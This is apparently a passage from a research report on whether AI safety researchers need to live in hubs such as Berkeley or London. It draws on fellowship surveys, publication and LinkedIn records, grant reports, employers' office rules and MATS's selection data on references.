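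The extension has since grown to about 80 fellows in each six-month cohort, according to MATS's job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026). If about half still worked remotely, four cohorts would be enough to detect a difference between remote fellows and the rest of about 11 percentage points in the share employed. MATS would need to record each fellow's city during the extension and at the follow-up, and get most fellows to respond.

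### Papers and citations after the programme

MATS's publication records cover more people than its surveys do and don't depend on anyone filling in a form. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another page of the unsigned website, counts papers and citations for alumni of the fifth to ninth programmes. It assigns each person to their last cohort, which separates people who did only the main programme from those who went on to an extension.

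| Programme | Published, main programme only | Published, stayed for an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Over these four programmes, 75% of the extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months in a hub could be one reason, since much of the extension takes place in London. But extension fellows also had more time, continuing support from MATS and, at least in 2024, a mentor's endorsement that the others may not have had. The 2024 extension group had one of the higher publication rates in the table (76%), although nearly half of its fellows worked remotely. The records don't include locations, so they can't show whether the remote fellows published less than those at LISA.

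Citations differ less between the two groups, at least among people who finished long enough ago for citations to build up. Extension fellows from the fifth programme averaged 46 citations, compared with 42 for those who did only the main programme. In the sixth programme, the averages were 38 and 33. These averages use raw citation counts for groups of 25 to 42 people, so a single popular paper could account for either gap.

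The publication records can also be used to check whether people who answer MATS's surveys resemble other alumni. Among 2025 respondents from the fifth, sixth and seventh programmes, 49 of 63 (78%) reported a publication. In the records, 146 of the 199 people from those programmes (73%) had one, so respondents were only slightly more likely to have published than alumni in general. The true difference was probably somewhat larger, because the records include papers published after the survey. The two sources may also count different kinds of publication. Still, if people who didn't answer the 2024 survey were also fairly similar to those who did, the lower bound of 36% is far too low.

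### What alumni credit, and whether it requires a hub

In both surveys, alumni reported how MATS had helped them. In 2024, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills when they were applying for jobs, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. In 2025, 32 people mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from MATS staff.

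Alumni in the 2025 survey named skills most often on this list, and connections ranked third. According to the survey's summary, however, connections and résumés dominate and alumni name skills less often. Skills fall behind only if résumés, connections and references are added together. Combining them hides the difference that matters most to someone outside a hub, which is that some of these benefits are much easier to get remotely than others.

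Mentors can teach research skills over video calls, as SPAR mentors do every week. Fellows in the 2024 extension who worked on interpretability said they had learned from software tools and tutorials, and others by trial and error. But fellows also learn from each other. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. One described absorbing a picture of the field from seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties. Some of what alumni reported as skill may have come from sharing an office.

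The résumé benefit probably depends less on location. MATS is a strong credential partly because it is hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. An employer who values that selection has little reason to care whether the fellow worked in Berkeley or at home. Mentors can also write references for people they supervised remotely, and in MATS's own selection, references from people at AI safety organisations were more closely associated with success than any other kind.

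Connections are harder to replace. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about. The median fellow from summer 2023 had met six potential collaborators. AI Safety Camp's median respondent had five contacts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a contact is someone the respondent had spoken to, who may not be a potential collaborator.

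Alumni often linked their connections to a place. One thought they could never have refined their ideas as well outside Berkeley. Another joined the LISA office because of MATS and made many more contacts there, including friends at several organisations who passed on information. A remote fellow probably would not have met the same people, though they might have met others through online projects.

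In-person contact may matter most for starting organisations. Respondents to MATS's 2024 survey reported founding the research groups Timaeus and Cadenza Labs, as well as PRISM Eval, which tests AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says on MATS's website that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let him and his colleagues watch one another work before committing to anything. MATS claims that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded active safety or security start-ups.

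Founders choose what their organisations work on and whom they hire. If Hobbhahn is right, never spending time in a hub may reduce people's influence more than their chances of employment, because they can get a job by applying but usually need to know a co-founder already. This evidence is only suggestive, since people who tried to start something with a MATS colleague and failed don't appear on MATS's website.

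A few months in a hub doesn't meet everyone's need for contacts. In the 2024 survey, 46% of alumni said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations. These may have been mainly people who had gone home and lost touch, or people in Berkeley who wanted more contacts. Splitting the responses by city would be one of the easiest ways to learn whether the contacts from a visit last.

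In a testimonial on MATS's website, alumnus Jay Bailey describes returning to Australia after the program, winning funding for a project with a collaborator he had met at MATS, and getting much further in hiring processes than before. He later worked at the UK AI Security Institute, though it is unclear from the website whether he moved to London. His case shows that a collaboration begun during a visit can continue from a long distance. MATS chose the testimonial to attract applicants, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

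### What applicants would have done without MATS

Many alumni believe that MATS changed what they achieved. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without it. But that figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and alumni can only guess what they would have achieved without MATS. The outcomes of applicants MATS rejected are better evidence of the program's effect.

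Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and co-founded LISA, said in a reply to Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp that MATS was then accepting about 15% of applicants. He thought many of those it rejected were capable researchers or engineers who had no better option, since independent research was worse for them. He expected that without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a hub anyway, and hope that a mentor would answer their emails.

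If Kidd is right, people who don't get a fellowship in Berkeley usually move there anyway. MATS alumni would then be a misleading comparison group for people who stay at home, because many alumni would have moved even if MATS had rejected them. Some of the people struggling in Berkeley would also be rejected applicants who moved without a job or mentor, and an average for movers should include them. Kidd gives no figures, and his account describes people keen enough to move for an uncertain chance. Applicants with children or without visas presumably do something else.

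In another comment, Kidd says he thinks the best course for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job that builds their skills, although he admits that either can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who believes very powerful AI is near. This advice is less tied to place, since both options are available in hundreds of cities. Someone who follows it might enter AI safety from home three or four years later, long after researchers surveying a fellowship's applicants would have stopped following up.

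MATS already has the records it needs to find out what rejected applicants do. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list. Those who never got a place would be similar to the weakest successful applicants, and MATS could look up both groups two years later, as BlueDot did with its students. If many of those left on the list had moved to Berkeley or London anyway, Kidd's account would look right. If most had stayed where they were and some had found safety jobs, they would be some of the best evidence yet about entering the field from a distance.

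Kidd has also set out the case for choosing fellows partly at random. He imagined a typical cohort of more than 100 fellows, with results after 6 to 18 months. He thought the risk would fall on the wider world rather than on the participants, presumably because a lottery would turn away some people who would have done valuable work. Such a trial would measure the combined effect of mentor, stipend, office and city. To isolate the effect of the city, MATS would have to admit people first and then randomly assign them to work in a hub or from home. It could do this only with fellows who had the visas and the freedom to accept either.

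## Career and grant records of fellows and independent researchers

Apart from alumni surveys, the sources on what people did next are LinkedIn profiles, which list former fellows' jobs, and funders' reports, which list the independent researchers who received funding. Both have gaps and omit most of the information needed to compare researchers who moved to a hub with those who did not.

### Clay's 647 profiles

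Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Clay chose programmes he thought could lead directly to a job, and went through the profiles by hand. Most of the programmes focus on research, but Talos and Tarbell focus on placing people in organisations.

Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS, but a reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni at the time. The reader suggested that some of the others had moved to fields where the name MATS means little, and that some senior people had removed it to avoid messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation more likely. If so, the profiles make fellows look more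 likely to stay in AI safety than they are. A stayer whose local employer has never heard of MATS would also have little reason to list it.

These gaps could mean that Clay's preliminary finding, that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, is too high. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, and the missing alumni are only half as likely to be in the field, the true share is 60%. If the profiles cover a third, the same assumption gives 53%. Clay also worked quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted. He thinks the result is roughly right but warns against treating it as a conclusion. Including current fellows probably raises the figure a little, since they are presumably working on AI safety.

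Clay's tables don't give locations. The LinkedIn profiles may be more useful, because people can enter a city for each job as well as their current city. Clay offers the raw data to people who explain what they want it for. Somebody could use it to look up where each fellow worked before and after the programme, although remote employees may well enter the city of their employer's office.

### Who takes a second fellowship

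Clay counted how many fellows went on to another fellowship, and one of his nine programmes, Apart Research's, was remote. Apart runs weekend research competitions and invites promising teams to a fellowship of three to six months. It described both as "remote-first" in a funding proposal. Its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* lists effective remote teamwork among the qualities Apart looks for in fellows, and its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Project Manager*, describes the teams as globally distributed. Some of Apart's fellows may still have lived in Berkeley or London.

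| Fellowship | Where fellows worked | Profiles | Took another fellowship afterwards | Had taken one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | Remotely | 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| MATS | Mainly Berkeley and London | 218 | 15 (6.9%) | 33 (15.1%) |
| ERA | Cambridge, England | 84 | 17 (20.2%) | 8 (9.5%) |

Clay found that Apart's fellows were about two and a half times as likely as MATS's to take another fellowship, a difference of 10.4 percentage points. Only nine Apart fellows did so, so chance could account for much of the difference. Its standard error is about 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. If two of the nine had taken jobs instead, the difference would have been under 7 points.

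Even the gap that Clay found is hard to attribute to remote work, because ERA's fellows meet in person in Cambridge and took second fellowships slightly more often than Apart's did. The difference between ERA and MATS is 13.4 points, with an interval of about 4 to 23, so it is better established than the difference between Apart and MATS.

Career stage is a more likely explanation for ERA's figure. ERA described its 2023 programme as an eight-week summer fellowship for junior researchers, who may need more training before applying for jobs. The MATS extension serves much the same purpose as a second fellowship but probably isn't listed as one on LinkedIn. Cambridge is also outside the two hubs as defined here, so distance from Berkeley and London could still contribute. The three programmes differ in length, subject and selection, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

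The way Clay assigned people to programmes adds another uncertainty. He found nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, two AI policy programmes, but his table shows only four IAPS fellows who had done any other fellowship. Even if all four had gone from GovAI to IAPS and back, that would make only eight moves, so some people who did both programmes must be missing from the IAPS row, perhaps because Clay counted them only under GovAI. If he did the same with people who went from Apart to MATS, Apart's true rate would be higher than 17.3%.

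Even an accurate rate would be hard to interpret, because a second fellowship can be a good or bad sign. Some people take one because nobody has offered them a job. Others want a better mentor or a different subject, and a remote fellow may want to meet people in Berkeley. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship. One reader compared it to students trying several internships before they graduate, and another wondered how many fellows mainly needed the money and would have preferred a grant. The profiles don't include people's reasons for taking a second fellowship, so a higher rate at Apart wouldn't show that its fellows had done worse.

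Apart Research's own account of its alumni mentions jobs but is no more useful for measuring success. In the funding proposal, Apart reports that two early fellows got positions at Oxford and a third became a contractor for METR. In a later appeal for donations, it names METR and CAIF as employers of its alumni, and Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security as organisations alumni started. Apart doesn't say how many fellows found no job or where the successful ones live.

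### From remote programmes into MATS

The strongest technical links in Clay's data connect MATS to programmes that people can do from home. He counted 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, and 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp. ARENA comes next, with 7 links to MATS. If each of the 22 links to SPAR and the camp represents a different person, those people make up about a tenth of the MATS fellows in his data.

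Clay counted moves in both directions together, but at least 7 of the 22 links must be moves from the remote programmes to MATS, since by his count only 15 MATS fellows took any fellowship afterwards. The real number is probably much higher, because SPAR and AI Safety Camp mainly take newcomers and a MATS graduate would gain less from joining them.

For these people, working remotely was an early step towards spending time in a hub. SPAR or the camp may have given them a project to describe in their MATS application, or they may already have been strong enough to get in without one. The links also don't show how likely this route is to work. SPAR had 309 mentees in one 2025 round, and many of them presumably never applied to MATS. But Clay warns that people are much less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn, so he will have missed some who did both.

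He also found five links between Apart and SPAR. Those people went from one remote programme to another without having to leave home. The data don't show whether they later found remote jobs.

### Grants for working independently

For years, many independent researchers applied for income from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, including stipends for people outside universities and companies. In its 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research used the fund's database to estimate that paying a researcher cost about $80,000 a year. Grants that included "upskilling", or time to learn the field, averaged $53,000 a year. Arb put the base salary of technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000, far more than the grants paid. Living somewhere cheaper than Berkeley would have made up part of the difference.

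Individual awards were close to Arb's estimate for researchers. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists $82,298 for Samuel Brown to study alignment for twelve months and $40,000 for six months of work by Logan Smith. Later that year, one of the fund's managers wrote in a fundraising post that a typical stipend was about $100,000 a year.

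The post also reported that the fund had begun to support fewer people at the very start of their careers and more who were in mid-career or already had some training. The manager gave MATS fellows as an example. In a typical cohort, more than two-thirds applied to the fund, many with competitive proposals. A good share of the independent researchers on grants may therefore have just spent several months in a hub, which is another reason not to treat independent researchers as people who stayed away from hubs.

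The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, so these figures are historical. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, the charity programme that housed it. The average is about $42,000 per grant, or roughly six months of research at Arb's rate, though some of the money went to organisations. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head explains that its managers considered their other work more valuable, and that many more funders now support AI safety. He adds that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward for the parent charity.

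Independent researchers can still apply to the replacement fund, which accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time, typically for $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). But the fund started with only about $1 million, enough to support one person for about ten years at the 2024 stipend. EA Funds also argues that the field already has many ways to train people and too few organisations to employ them, so someone starting an organisation fits the fund's priorities better than someone who wants to keep working alone.

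Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors choose projects together. Its first round was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million, and it accepts individuals and organisations outside the United States. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Apply for Funding* lists career development and transition grants, which can pay for graduate study or professional training. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes another programme that accepts individuals, but it mainly funds field-building rather than research.

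Open application forms probably help people outside the hubs most, because they are less likely to know a grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted its successor to keep accepting applications from people without an introduction. One reader replied to the announcement of the fund's closure with a prediction that much of the remaining money would still go to friends and former colleagues of the people distributing it, because the field is so small. The fund has not published figures that would test this, such as success rates for applicants who did and didn't know a manager.

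### What a grant record leaves out

The main table in Zhang and colleagues' report gives each grantee's name and the amount, purpose and date of the award. These details show that someone was paid for a particular piece of work, and sometimes that the funding lasted. For example, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000 in one of the fund's early rounds and $121,575 in the round the report covers. A stipend is better evidence of a research career than a forum post, because someone judged the work worth paying for.

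The table has no column for location, though the report's longer descriptions of a few grants occasionally reveal it, as with $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, in the Bay Area. Even an address could mislead, because another organisation often handles the money. FAR AI, based in Berkeley, administered a grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, but that doesn't show where either of them worked. In the eleven months the report covers, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. An earlier report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), left out 52 grantees who had received $1.41 million between them.

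A grant record doesn't show why the payments stopped. A researcher whose grants end after six months may have joined a company, found another funder or given up. Zhang and colleagues believe that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding human-readable concepts inside a language model. Anyone who measures success by continued grants would count these researchers as failures. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many were hired or whether they had to move to San Francisco.

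The same report describes a disagreement about the value of that independent work. Its main author, Linchuan Zhang, thought that research on sparse autoencoders by both the independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety replied that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to justify other researchers building on it. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. If the critic was right, an independent researcher could choose the right problem at the right time and still have less influence than a company team. The company's greater resources could explain that difference, regardless of where the researcher lived.

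The fund's managers judged, when assessing Mukobi's application, that a master's degree carried fewer risks than independent research because universities usually offer more social support and more protection for students' mental health. Living far from a research hub could make isolation worse, but a researcher working alone in Berkeley might also be isolated.

Other funders publish even less about individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* reports $6,725,013 in grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024 as a single total. Open Philanthropy says elsewhere that it publishes less follow-up on individual grants than it first planned. Instead, staff usually call grantees about every six months and report internally on what they learn. Open Philanthropy may therefore know a lot about how its grantees' careers developed, but outsiders can't check whether those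 in hubs did better.

### Following up the fund's early grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) evaluated the results of 23 grants from two early rounds, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the awards. He mainly searched Google and two online forums, and left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
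|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Sempere refers to a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to those eleven (41%). Both figures are uncertain because he could find little about six of the grants. If all six had gone well, the success rate by number of grants would have been 74%. The results measure projects against the fund's expectations, so they don't show how many grantees were still doing research two years later.

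Sempere was initially inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but changed his mind after following up on some of the grants and finding work that was unpublished or hard to find. Missing information could be a particular problem for researchers outside the hubs. A funder in Berkeley may hear about an unfinished project from someone who shares an office with its author, but is likely to miss the same project in a city where they know nobody.

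He also noticed that grantees did better when they had already done similar work. He suggested that people may need to start unpaid, show what they can do, and get funding later. That would favour people with savings, which last longer in a cheap city than in Berkeley or London.

Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private to avoid embarrassing people whose projects had failed. One of the two he published concerns someone outside the hubs. Vyacheslav Matyuhin had received $50,000 for Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs, and that it had since moved online and was getting 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the project as successful as expected, but noted that it was hard to judge without speaking Russian.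 Matyuhin was organising a community rather than doing research, so the case shows only that someone far from Berkeley could win a grant and use it well.

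## How employers and selectors choose, and where distance enters

A grant can pay for research in any city, but most salaried AI safety jobs are based in an office. Job advertisements show whether someone outside a hub can apply, but who gets hired seems to depend heavily on who can vouch for the applicant.

### What six employers require

Six employers with main offices in the Bay Area illustrate the range of office rules: two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four non-profits, METR, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research and FAR AI. The sample includes no government body or London start-up, so it is a poor guide to office rules at the AI Security Institute or Apollo Research.

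OpenAI wants its safety researchers in San Francisco three days a week and helps new employees relocate. Its advertisements for *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, for *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, and for the agent safety post it was advertising in September 2026 all include this rule and mention no remote alternative. A fourth advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, has the same rule but adds that the team is open to "exceptional remote candidates" who can work independently.

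Anthropic asks for less time in the office, with a minimum of 25% for all staff, according to its January 2026 job listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Some roles need more, and Anthropic prefers people in the Bay Area for this one. It sets the same minimum for an alignment post paid in pounds. That is about five working days a month, so a researcher in Leeds could in principle keep a London job by spending one week a month there.

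METR seems to have become stricter about location. In April 2025, it advertised a research post as Berkeley (preferred), hybrid or remote. By August 2026, it was telling applicants for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* that technical staff were in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, and asking them to mention if this was a problem. In the same month, it was still willing to be flexible about location for a similar post, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

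A job feed from METR (2026) also contains a general application form that describes remote work as "not a complete dealbreaker" for technical applicants but requires operations applicants to relocate. The August advertisements are a better guide, because METR created the form in January 2023 and the benefits it lists are much more limited than those on METR's current careers page.

ARC, which does theoretical work on alignment, shares its Berkeley office with METR and Redwood Research. In October 2025, ARC preferred people who could work there full time but was open to discussing remote or part-time work. Redwood's careers page lists no location requirement. In November 2026, its page on the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*Redwood Research*) listed five openings on the US West Coast, with visa sponsorship available.

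FAR AI is the only one of the six that offers remote work as a standard option. Applicants for its *Research Scientist* job, advertised in April 2026, can work in Berkeley or from home in most countries, as long as they overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. If that day starts at 9 am, a researcher in Warsaw would work until 8 pm and one in Delhi until 11.30 pm or later. FAR AI offers engineers a similar choice in *Research Engineer*, and by June a reposted version of *Research Scientist* listed Singapore as a second office.

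| Employer | Date | Time in the office | Remote option for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June to September 2026 | Three days a week | In one of four advertisements, for exceptional candidates |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | At least 25% | None stated |
| METR | August 2026 | Three to five days a week | Negotiable for some posts |
| ARC | October 2025 | Full time preferred | Open to discussion |
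| Redwood Research, on the 80,000 Hours board | November 2026 | Not stated | None listed |
| FAR AI, in *Research Scientist* | April 2026 | None for remote staff | Most countries |

FAR AI also pays the least of the six, among those whose salaries are known. It offered research scientists $120,000 to $190,000, depending partly on location. OpenAI's alignment science post started at $250,000, METR's infrastructure post at about $286,000, Anthropic's at $315,000 and Redwood's research posts at $350,000. Bay Area rents would offset some of the difference, and companies pay more than non-profits for many reasons, so remote work alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, a researcher who can only consider FAR AI gives up a lot of possible income.

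Several of these employers help with visas for foreign applicants who are willing to move. METR says it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, and that as a non-profit it can avoid the H-1B lottery. Anthropic employs an immigration lawyer but warns that it can't get a visa for every role and candidate. FAR AI sponsors visas for staff who work in person, and applicants who can't get one may still be able to work from home.

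### How many posts are open to remote workers

The best recent count comes from a small job board, AI Safety Careers. On 26 May 2026, its *Remote AI Safety Jobs* page showed 97 remote roles, about 19% of the board's 504 active roles. The share is probably lower for research posts, because the board also covers corporate compliance and government policy. Its remote list even includes work for xAI, at $45 to $100 an hour, checking legal and compliance material used to improve the company's models, which few people would call AI safety research.

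For an older count in the forum thread *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, one contributor filtered the 80,000 Hours board by city. Of its 112 roles in AI safety and policy, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 (31%) were somewhere else or remote. The last group includes every other city, so the remote share must have been well below a third.

If the May 2026 board is typical, fewer than one in five AI safety research posts are advertised as remote. Advertisements don't show the negotiated exceptions that METR, ARC and OpenAI all allow for, or the jobs that employers fill without advertising. A stayer with a strong record may therefore have more options than the boards suggest, but a newcomer is unlikely to be in a position to ask for an exception.

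### Why employers want people in one place

The same forum thread contains a detailed defence of working in one place by a member of the three-person team that then ran LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The writer had looked for remote alignment work, found nothing suitable, and changed their mind about whether working remotely was a good idea.

This writer says remote work goes well when people can specify tasks in advance. The writer's previous employer, a technology company, planned its projects a quarter ahead, and distance rarely mattered there. AI safety organisations often don't yet know what they should be doing, and working it out requires a lot of conversation among people who share background knowledge. They also tend to be small, with few managers to coordinate remote staff.

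The writer guessed that the LessWrong team would perform 30% to 40% worse remotely even if it did only ordinary software development, and thought its research would suffer more. This is one person's impression of an unusual team, and experiments on remote employees are better evidence about productivity.

Anthropic's minimum office time is less than half of OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's way of working seems to favour keeping everyone together. Its advertisement describes its research as "big science", done by one cohesive team on a few large projects. FAR AI is more direct evidence that a small safety organisation can function without putting everyone in one office. By the time of its April advertisement, it had more than 30 staff and had produced over 40 papers, while hiring across most of the world. It might have produced more from a single office.

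Another contributor to the thread replied that if alignment is the most important problem in history, employers should be more willing to hire people who can't relocate. This contributor thought willingness to move was only weakly related to ability, which is hard to dispute when family or immigration law prevents a move. A third contributor had been very unhappy living in the Bay Area and refused to go back.

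*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that relocation rules reduce the supply of mid-career talent in particular. It also warns that concentrating people in a few cities encourages groupthink, and gives the differing priorities of the British and Bay Area communities as an example of useful disagreement. It suggests that local offices could give remote employees company and a better place to work. But it acknowledges that concentration may have large benefits, in which case new hubs could do more harm than good by drawing people away from existing ones, even if the new hubs helped those who can't move.

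A shortage of managers is a better reason to require office attendance from juniors than from experienced people, who need less supervision. OpenAI's exception for remote candidates who can work independently is consistent with this. An employer that requires everyone to relocate therefore loses many of the mid-career people it could most easily manage remotely.

### The reference that employers trust

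In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which he presents as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Fewer interviews covered governance jobs than technical ones.

Technical organisations reported having too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so money alone doesn't let an organisation grow. Many therefore hire only people who can contribute almost immediately with little guidance. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

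According to Teichman, employers rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they know. Either tells them more than credentials, interviews or even publications. One complaint in the report is that every professor calls their students brilliant, which makes ordinary academic references nearly useless.

A made-up example shows how much a recommender's calibration matters. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants could do a job well. A researcher whom the employer knows would recommend 16 of those 20 and only 8 of the other 80, so two-thirds of the people they recommend (16 of 24) could do the job. A generous professor would recommend 19 of the 20 but also 68 of the other 80, so only 22% of the people they recommend (19 of 87) could do the job, barely better than the 20% expected from choosing at random.

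MATS has an interest in this finding, since it runs a fellowship that supplies such references. It also chose which organisations to interview, using its own knowledge of the field. When a reader asked how well the previous edition, from 2024, had predicted employers' needs, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. The account is still plausible, because supervisors' time is scarce and a bad hire uses up a lot of it.

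Teichman's report doesn't discuss remote work, but the preference for known referees could put people outside hubs at a disadvantage. Many of the researchers whose judgement employers trust work in Berkeley, San Francisco or London. Someone who shares an office with them can offer to help with an experiment and, if it goes well, become a regular collaborator, while a researcher in Warsaw must first persuade a stranger to reply to an email. If that fails, the Warsaw researcher applies with a reference from a local professor, and an employer that can't risk a bad hire picks the candidate it can assess more easily. That candidate then gains colleagues who can vouch for them next time, so a small early advantage in contacts could grow into a large one over a career.

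The people who match candidates with jobs may add to the effect of distance. When 80,000 Hours advertised for headhunters, it looked for people who had networks in fields such as AI safety and who lived in, or would move to, the Bay Area, Washington or London. It noted that many of the organisations it serves operate there. Neither the network nor the location was essential, but headhunters like these will naturally hear about more candidates in their own cities than elsewhere.

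A remote mentor can still observe how someone works and tell employers about it. SPAR's mentors from well-known safety employers, for example, can write the references that Teichman's interviewees trust. But they will have seen less of a mentee's work, because someone who works 10 hours a week for 12 weeks completes 120 hours, a quarter of what a full-time fellow does in the same period. Some employers told Teichman that even a three-month full-time fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

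Contributing to open-source software is another way to build a record of collaboration. METR, for example, tests language models with Inspect, an open-source tool hosted in a British government account on GitHub. People in any country can propose changes to it, respond to criticism and become known to its maintainers. This would demonstrate engineering skill better than research taste, the ability to pick promising questions. Teichman describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

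Employers can also gather the evidence themselves. FAR AI gives applicants a paid work trial of one or two weeks. METR's *Careers* describes an in-person trial of about two days, with travel and lodging reimbursed, so an applicant from far away needs a short trip and, in some cases, a visa. A few of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. They also liked the idea of a standard form for mentors to rate fellows' research taste, speed, communication and independence. The form would help remote researchers if mentors from remote programmes used it too, because employers could then compare ratings without knowing each mentor personally.

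Even an excellent reference would not be enough to get some jobs. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic separate safety research from building safety measures into their products, and they fill many of the product jobs from their own engineering staff. Teichman reports that nobody can learn this product work outside such a company. Employers also expect AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, which would remove some of the jobs where a newcomer could earn a reference.

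### References in MATS's 2026 selection

MATS's selection records allow a partial test of whether the right referee helps. MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the final stage. Mentors ranked 189 of those 804 as people they would take, and 126 received offers.

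Each applicant could name up to two referees, and MATS used an AI system to sort the referees by type of employer. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports how often mentors ranked applicants with each type of referee. The groups overlap because an applicant's two referees could be of different types.

| Type of referee | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
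| AI safety organisation | 250 | 49 (19.6%) |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 (11.3%) |
| AI or machine learning company | 324 | 33 (10.2%) |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 (4.4%) |

Mentors ranked 19.6% of the MATS applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 8.9% (137 of 1,541) of those who had only other kinds of referee. The gap of 10.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 8.9% excludes 412 people with no categorised reference, only 3 of whom were ranked. MATS collects references at the second stage, so many of these people had probably dropped out or failed before giving one. Including them would misleadingly lower the figure to 7.2%.

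Applicants with a safety referee were therefore about twice as likely to succeed. However, 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked (74%) had no such referee, so having one was not a requirement. The low rate for people with referees from other industries may matter more to someone changing careers in mid-life, who often has only former managers to ask. MATS's commentary puts government referees in the same unfavourable group, but its table shows that mentors ranked 12.2% of applicants who had one, compared with 8.3% of those who didn't.

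The reference itself may not have caused much of this difference. People who already know someone at a safety organisation have often done relevant work, and that work would impress a mentor anyway. The type of referee also did not directly affect the scores that decided who reached the final stage. Mentors read the references only once applicants had reached that stage, so it is a better place to look for an effect.

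MATS analysed 791 final-stage applicants for empirical research, which mostly involves experiments on AI models. It measured how well having a safety referee predicted success, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher value on some measure than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Having a safety referee scored 0.568, with a 95% interval of 0.533 to 0.607.

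For a measure with only two values, such as having a safety referee or not, the AUC has a simple meaning:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of successful applicants with the referee − share of unsuccessful applicants with the referee) ÷ 2

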